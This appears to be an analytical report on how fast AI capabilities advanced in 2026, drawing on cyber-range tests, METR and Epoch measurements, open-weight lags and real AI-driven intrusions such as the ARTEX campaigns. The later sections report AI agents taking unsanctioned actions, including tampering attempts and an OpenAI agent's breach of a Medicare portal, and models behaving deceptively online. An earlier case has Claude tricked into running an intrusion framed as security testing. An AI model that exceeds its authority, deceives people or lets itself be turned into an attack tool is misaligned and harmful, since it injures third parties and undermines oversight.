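How the models succeeded may matter more than the score. They formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. They seem not to have been limited to recognising weaknesses that people had already found and written down.

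### What Zero Energy leaves out

Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The systems lacked the security updates released since September, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop customers from carrying out attacks.

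The biggest omission is that no security team was watching the network, so a model did not need to avoid detection. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

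Both of Haigh's points fit the results of another test. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks. But the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%, and Irregular saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

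The models became much better at breaking in but hardly any better at hiding, which is the best evidence against reading the Zero Energy result as a general leap in hacking. An organisation with a good security team therefore keeps its main advantage, which is detecting intruders, but this is little comfort to one that nobody monitors. However, Irregular's test came before GPT-6.2 Astra, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that AISI called its own findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results.

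AISI also wrote that there was no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow down, a stronger statement than it had made in May. AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout 2026, and progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Forecasts that are repeatedly too low are a reason to expect faster progress than they suggest, but they are weaker evidence about how long the fast progress will last.

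### Other measures of progress

If AISI's tests were misleading in some way of their own, other groups' measurements should look different. Mostly they don't.

AISI borrowed the time-horizon method from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models. METR's tasks come from software engineering and AI research, and its best-known figures use a 50% success rate. Lyptus Research applied the same method to hacking with the help of ten professional security experts, as described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

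| Estimate | Type of task | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | from 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | from late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | from 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | from 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's results | Software | from late 2024 | 4.2 months |

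The recent estimates are all between four and six months, and those that go back further all show slower progress. The agreement is reassuring, but the groups use the same method on many of the same models, so if human working time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI, all of the estimates share that flaw.

METR's tests have also become too easy. METR (2026) updated its collection of tasks in January, but even the new version had relatively few that the latest models could not do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had just forecast that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of 2026. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

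She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after the previous record holder. The interval is consistent with anything from almost no progress in that time to a thirteenfold increase in the horizon.

Ballerano reported that by September METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models succeeded at nearly all its long tasks. The latest value for the frontier is therefore something like "16 hours or more". The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

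The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, so it can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then joined Fable 5.2 at the top.

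The index's points don't correspond to an everyday unit such as hours or percentages, so it makes no sense to ask when a score of 174 will double. The index can still show whether progress is speeding up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's horizons, starting in October 2024. These figures cover public models. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's study of Anthropic's internal data suggests that progress there has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025.

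A single score for general ability is a weak indicator of hacking ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. (Epoch AI's November newsletter put GPT-6 Astra at 169, so scores can shift a little after a model's release.) Despite this small gap, GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Steady general improvement can produce a sudden change in what a model can do once it becomes good enough to complete the last difficult step. This is one reason a smooth curve is a poor guide to the month in which a particular attack becomes possible.

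### Ability in tests and at work

AISI's horizons and ranges, METR's horizons and the Epoch index all measure ability, the earliest of the four stages at which AI can change, but not access, use or effects. For Zero Energy, they also don't measure what an ordinary customer could make the model do, because the public versions have safeguards. But the low cost of a run suggests that cost will deter few attackers who get hold of a similar model without safeguards.

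There is also a dispute about whether tests exaggerate ability itself. Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a broader case, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He writes that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He thinks test designers favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier.

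This is a strong objection to using time horizons to predict when AI will replace researchers or office workers, but it applies less well to hacking. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt to get into a system has worked, and a model can use that feedback to correct its mistakes and try again. AISI found that extra computing power helped most in areas with this kind of feedback, including coding, mathematics and cyber security. A real attack is messy mainly because defenders can notice it and respond, and AISI has so far left human defenders out of its cyber ranges.

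## What can speed up or slow down AI within months

A doubling time is an average over a year or more, so an organisation that has to act within weeks or months also needs to know what could make AI change faster or slower than that. The quickest changes need no new model. Other changes affect how fast developers make new models, or how soon the public can download one as good as the restricted models.

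### More from the same model

The easiest way to get more out of a model is to let it work for longer. When Lyptus Research tested GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks, its time horizon was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. At Lyptus's recent rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, new models would take about ten months to bring the same gain of nearly 1.8 doublings. A user with access to the model can get it by paying for five times as many tokens.

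The ten-month equivalent is rough and comes from one model on one set of tasks, and extra thinking seems to help less in other kinds of work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models plan AI experiments. They changed the software around Anthropic's Opus 5.0 so that the model had to keep thinking while an experiment ran. The model began to write down predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment. It used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently, but cost 53% more. On their trend, that efficiency gain equals 1.4 months of progress. However, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the change may not have helped.

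Better software can also lower the price. In early trials, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to how their software reused text the model had already read, which cut the cost of running the model about fivefold without changing its results. Attackers and defenders on a fixed budget could spend such savings on more attempts.

Developers also improve models between releases, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but AISI has too few results to express that gain in months. The public can see a bigger jump when a company releases a model it has had for some time. When METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, the company had three finished but unreleased models. It had completed the first in July, at least three months earlier, and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi pointed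 out that someone who looks only at public models could see Mythos as a single step in otherwise steady progress, but that reading no longer works once the internal models are included.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's findings are in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

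METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

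The faster growth in scores is an observation, but METR inferred its cause. The researchers were confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but called that number very uncertain. Staff told them that AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely contributes on its own.

In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. A researcher who writes a program in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the experiment to finish.

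The estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. It could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

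METR did not estimate an acceleration in hacking ability. If progress in hacking had sped up by the same factor of 1.9, AISI's doubling time would shrink from 4.7 months to about 2.5.

TasteVal concerns a skill that AI would need in order to speed up research further, namely designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In each of its eight tasks, the model under test proposes an experiment. A second model, the same one in every test, writes the code and runs it. The first model then reads the results and proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of computing time on one AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Their main measure is

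compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

where both reach the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, relative to the expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ because the last improvements in a task usually take the longest, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. AI now reaches a good result much sooner than it did a year ago, but its progress beyond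 that result has not sped up in the same way.

The tasks were also tidier than real research because the model could always check its score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell to about half their usual value or less, although with so few tasks this could be chance. They also found no entirely new component in 540 of the models' solutions, or in the human experts' solutions. So a lack of originality didn't put the models behind these experts, but it could matter more over years of research than over 40 hours of computing.

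TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test how well the model chooses one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write research proposals based on the scientific literature up to 2025, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to the researchers' but fell far behind in their concrete approaches.

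### From observed acceleration to forecasts for 2027

METR's report had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group had already changed its dates more than once. In December 2025 its model gave May 2031 as the typical date for AI that can develop software almost by itself, about four years later than its earlier model, according to Isshiki (一色) in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. By April the forecasters were moving their dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' timelines had become only slightly shorter.

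On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

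They calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. This is good evidence that the acceleration surprised people who follow AI closely. It is weaker evidence for 2027, because the new forecasts rest largely on one company's data, and the group's own methods give expected dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

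In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also warns that small differences in acceleration can move the date a long way. A company planning for 2027 can treat the past year's faster progress as measured, with wide error bars, but the superhuman AI researcher is still a forecast.

### How soon others can download a similar model

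Restrictions on a model delay access to its capabilities only until someone publishes an open-weight equivalent. Most recent estimates put this delay at two to seven months, and much of the difference between them comes from what people compare.

Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer who works on language models, found that open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability by a short time. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he counts the days between the public release of an open-weight model's files and that of the earliest closed model with at least the same score on a general index. He uses a single version of the index so that scores from different years are comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its files came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody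 publishes a better open-weight model. Other open-weight models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind at release.

In cyber security the delay is about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of the Epoch index. In October the best open-weight model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores the closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

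| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | about 7 months |

Open-weight developers seem to catch up faster in general skills than in hacking. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, scored close to the leading closed models on popular tests in July, but a British test found it was far behind them in cyber abilities, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A developer that collects mostly everyday answers would probably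 copy everyday skills best. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a similar gap with GLM-5.2. That model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Raschka's estimate is also shorter because he counts only closed models that the public can use, which excludes restricted models such as Mythos Preview. The cyber estimates are more relevant to defenders worried about attackers getting a restricted model's abilities, and those estimates have been falling. AISI measured a delay of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder, though AISI regards the seven months on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests there.

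Developers can try to keep dangerous skills out of an open-weight model. Moonshot removed material about cyber attacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This doubled the model's failure rate, but its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between versions. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it on the missing material.

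Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026. If hacking ability takes six to seven months to spread to open-weight models, an open-weight equivalent was due roughly between early October and early November. A four-month delay gives early August, and a ten-month delay gives early February 2027.

GLM-5.3 arrived at about the expected time, but it is hard to tell whether it matched Mythos. In mid-October it was at the level closed models had reached between mid-March and mid-April. Mythos Preview, which was much better than its predecessors, appeared in the middle of that period, so the estimate would have to be accurate to within a few weeks to show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos or only with the weaker models before it. Anthropic's restrictions may also have lengthened the delay by making it harder for rivals to train on Mythos's answers.

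Even without matching Mythos, GLM-5.3 could already do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test at Epoch AI, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Few people can run the largest of these models at home. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind Firefox, lists a set-up with at least 64 AI chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on the index Mozilla used. The hardware needed limits hobbyists more than states or well-funded criminals. Small users can rent access instead, since almost any cloud provider can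 offer an open-weight model, but the provider may notice and stop an attack.

### What can hold AI back

Computing power grows quickly, but it cannot jump from one month to the next as a token budget can. The computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. At that rate, the quarterly additions take about 21 months to grow fivefold. One attacker can buy five times as many tokens for a task today, but there isn't enough capacity for most users to do so at once. Chip supply therefore limits how widely people can use AI at full strength more than it limits a single determined group.

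It has not stopped Chinese developers from staying within months of the frontier either, although only about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States. METR found that training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so someone watching only chip supplies would have missed it.

Governments can cut off access much faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Five Eyes agencies published their warning during the 19 days when the models were unavailable. The order removed access for defenders as well as attackers, and did not restrict open-weight models that other companies had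 already published.

Unpredictable access to American models may even speed up the spread of Chinese ones. According to the Hindustan Times article *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, the US government's approach was pushing users towards Chinese alternatives. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, customers used models from the top American and Chinese developers about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds, while use of the Chinese ones tripled. The government's approach is only one possible cause. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 that month, and Chinese models are much cheaper.

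Companies can also slow themselves down. On 12 September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect can be this small because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime and its competitors are free to carry on.

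### What a trend line would miss

A forecaster who extends past trends would probably be about right on computing power and not far wrong on the average time open-weight models take to catch up. A speed-up in research is harder to foresee. If one company progresses at 1.9 times its old rate for a year, a forecast based on the old rate will be almost 11 months behind. The forecaster can correct the forecast as new results come out, but companies publish those results late when they keep their best models to themselves.

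Larger token budgets can let a model do more than its tests suggested, even if the trend holds, because testers usually keep the budget fixed. The surprise is bigger when tokens are cheap and attackers can use an open-weight model. Suppose an attacker's model is six or seven months behind the frontier. If five times as many tokens are worth ten months of progress, as they were for GPT-5.3 Codex, the attacker can do more with that model than the frontier models did in tests with the smaller budget. A defender with a frontier model can also spend more and stay ahead. But a company that put off preparing because it expected a six-month delay may have had no delay at all.

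Restrictions on release, by contrast, can make progress look slower than it is. Along with the training delay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. Public test scores could then level off for a few months while the company's internal models keep improving, and jump when it releases them.

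## Whether attacks and everyday use have changed as quickly

By December 2026 some attackers were using AI to work faster and target far more organisations at once. There is less evidence that they were doing more damage. The British incident figures are the obvious place to look for such evidence, but they are hard to compare from year to year.

### A fall in serious incidents

The NCSC's Annual Review 2026, published on 3 November, covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026 (NCSC, *Understanding the threat*, 2026). The new totals below come from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), and the previous year's come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

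| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks | 1,727 | 1,831 | up 6% |
| Incidents the NCSC helped with | 429 | 337 | down 21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | down 61% |

The NCSC's count of serious attacks fell by three-fifths, from 204 to 80, in the year when Mythos appeared, but the NCSC may have changed what it counts. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025) described the 204 as incidents with a "substantial impact on the UK's national security, economy or critical infrastructure". In April 2026, seven months into the new reporting year, Horne said that the number of incidents remained "fairly steady", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reported. At the earlier rate of 17 a month, there would have been 119 incidents in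 those seven months, well above the 80 that the NCSC later gave for all twelve.

Horne's remark and the final total therefore can't both accurately describe the same count. He may have meant all the incidents the NCSC handles, or the agency may have tightened its definition between April and November. Another of his figures makes 80 look low. In a lecture at RUSI, a defence think tank in London, he said that in the year to May 2026 the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). These incidents were not necessarily all nationally significant, because an attack can affect a power company without threatening the electricity supply.

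The summary by the technology trade body techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*, gives the figure of 80 without mentioning the earlier 204 or a new definition. The categories were not entirely clear in 2025 either, when Horne said that over half of the incidents were nationally significant, but 204 out of 429 is 48%. The share passes half only if the 18 "highly significant" incidents are added, and these were presumably already among the 204.

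Until the NCSC explains the difference, the drop from 204 to 80 is not good evidence that attacks became less serious. The number of reports, which depends less on the agency's judgement, rose only slightly.

The Review is a weak test of the June statement because the year it covers ended ten weeks after the agencies published the statement. If attacks had doubled on 22 June and stayed at that level, the year's total would have been only about 19% higher.

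The government's yearly survey of businesses ended earlier still and is useful mainly as a baseline. Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* (2026) reports that 43% of businesses in the 2025/26 edition had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, roughly the same as the year before and down from 50% two years earlier. The share hit by ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, fell from 3% to 1%. However, the proportion that lost revenue or share value because of an attack rose from 2% to 5%, so attacks may already have been getting more expensive without becoming more common.

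### Old weaknesses and a new warning

According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC reported that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Most successful attackers still relied on familiar weaknesses. ITPro reported that 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four well-known ways, including phishing and the misuse of genuine accounts.

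On the day he published these findings, Horne also warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in "the coming months". ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes his reason, that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. The warning is consistent with the finding about new classes of attack, because existing methods can cause many more incidents when attackers use them more widely.

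Horne's warning is easier to test than the June statement because it is about something people can count. But "a real prospect" is not a term on the probability yardstick. The meaning of the NCSC's figure for serious incidents may also have changed, so it is unclear whether an unprecedented number would have to exceed 204, or how a new figure could be compared with that one.

### What AI did in real intrusions

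The first large case became public in November 2025, seven months before the June statement, when Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had tricked Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025), the law firm Paul Weiss' summary of Anthropic's report.

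That percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and it is hard to interpret. Choosing a target takes a person one decision, while examining the target's systems may take an AI agent thousands of steps. If each step counts equally, the AI's share will be high even when a person makes every important choice.

In a later, larger review of misuse, Anthropic collected 13,873 observations of malicious activity and could match every one to a category in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The 2025 campaign received the maximum risk score, although the attackers used no more techniques than a medium-risk group would. They stood out because they had an AI agent coordinate those techniques. MITRE ATT&CK has no category for this, so an analyst who only checks attacks against the catalogue would find nothing new. The NCSC may have missed similar changes when it looked for new classes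 of attack, depending on how its analysts define a class.

Most of the well-known cases from the second half of 2026 involve ARTEX, a free program that connects to an AI model and lets it plan and carry out an intrusion. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July for authorised security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarises a notice of 13 November in which the FBI said attackers were using the program by August. The developer withdrew it in October because of the abuse, but copies still circulate.

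The largest ARTEX campaign that security companies have described in detail began on 17 October. Over 11 days, a China-linked espionage group that the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. People picked the targets, set the goals and stepped in at decision points, while the AI decided which commands to run, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The techniques were familiar. In the attack on a Greek government body, the human operator even supplied login material from a 2022 file. It apparently still worked because nobody had replaced the keys.

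The pace was less familiar. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Issuing almost 40 times as many commands doesn't necessarily make an AI agent's progress 40 times as fast, since it may try many things that an expert would know to skip.

How often the group succeeded is much less certain. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, but the company told CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets were compromised, including cases where it had only moderate confidence. The estimated success rate of this AI-run campaign is therefore under 5% or 70%, depending on which of CrowdStrike's counts is used.

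Accounts of another ARTEX attack differ because one of them treats attempted logins as successful. In October a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 broke into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and used it to reach the company's customers. News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as reporting "attempted authentication against more than 2,250 downstream tenants", where a tenant is one customer's separate space in a cloud service. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the group had accessed all 2,250. The security firm Huntress found at least 162 compromised, about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

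The clearest evidence of harm to ordinary people comes from South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that an attacker who was probably based in China used ARTEX, with some help from Claude, to steal data from financial firms from late September to early October. The thefts exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police also arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

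iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a person remained in charge in the Vapor Panda campaign, and that Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. CrowdStrike described which tasks people and AI did but gave no percentage for AI's share, so we can't tell whether that share in the 2026 campaigns has grown from the 80% to 90% Anthropic reported.

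AI agents don't always make an intrusion quick, either. The security company Kaspersky described attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America that used a different AI agent. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed the agent, gaining control of the main administrator accounts took another three to four days.

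### A fast rise that did not need the best models

CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. The NCSC also reported a significant increase since September, with attackers knocking out some services and breaching some systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes these as "several" incidents. The NCSC usually handled 28 cases a month in the Review's year, so several incidents over almost three months would be a small part of its work.

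Shivam's *ARTEX explained* (2026) reports that by 5 November Check Point Research had found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX control panel. Infrawatch, which tracks ARTEX and similar tools, found them on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. These figures show how far the tools have spread within months, but they include any legitimate testers and leave out copies on private networks.

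Attack methods therefore changed within months of the June statement, but frontier models were mostly not the cause, contrary to what the agencies had expected. The rise in attacks came from ARTEX, a free program that made moderately good models easier to use. ARTEX can also use frontier models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These are cheap and fairly capable, and they did not visibly refuse when attackers presented the work as security testing.

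These attackers were mainly using ordinary mistakes, such as default passwords and badly configured systems, the NCSC wrote in guidance of 24 November. They did not depend on the newly discovered vulnerabilities that had caused so much worry about Mythos. A weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. A company that had followed the June advice to limit what outsiders can reach and tighten its logins would have been better protected, even though the agencies had a different threat in mind.

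Defenders can also still detect these attacks. Meyers told Korean reporters that organisations can spot and stop them if they monitor their systems around the clock, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. The FBI likewise said that ARTEX generates a lot of conspicuous traffic, but warned that defenders have little time to respond to it. The conspicuous traffic fits September's laboratory results, in which GPT-6 Astra was much better at breaking in than at hiding.

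The available counts don't show whether successful attacks have increased overall. CrowdStrike's figures of 45 and 126 count attacks by AI agents, so if a group that used to hack by hand switches to ARTEX, the count rises even though the total number of attacks stays the same. Security companies also find more attacks of a new kind once they know what to look for. The cost of attacks would be a better measure of harm. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press report, gives the NCSC's estimate of almost $20 billion a year for UK organisations, but no earlier figure for comparison. Its main example of a costly attack, which caused the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million in direct losses, happened in 2025, before ARTEX or Mythos existed.

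### Breaches that nobody ordered

Some AI agents have broken into real systems without an attacker telling them to. In a government-backed safety assessment in July 2026, researchers found 19 instances, across 10 test runs, of agents taking actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. In the most serious one, an agent tried and failed to tamper with an open-source software project, and the researchers found no evidence of harm.

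In June, the month of the Five Eyes statement, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. An official in Canberra who reviewed the evidence in July would have missed a case involving the government's own health data, and other cases may still be unreported. Counts of cases from recent months will therefore tend to be too low.

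In response to incidents of this kind, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that models had carried out unsanctioned actions and sometimes behaved deceptively on the open internet, and that detecting this afterwards would not be enough (NCSC, 2026). The June statement was about hostile attackers and their targets. Accidents with AI agents are an additional effect that arrived just as quickly.

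### Time from disclosure to exploitation

When someone discloses a vulnerability, defenders have to install a fix before attackers use the flaw. Security researchers often measure this as

time to exploitation = date of first known attack − date of public disclosure

A negative number means that attackers were using the flaw before the public knew about it.

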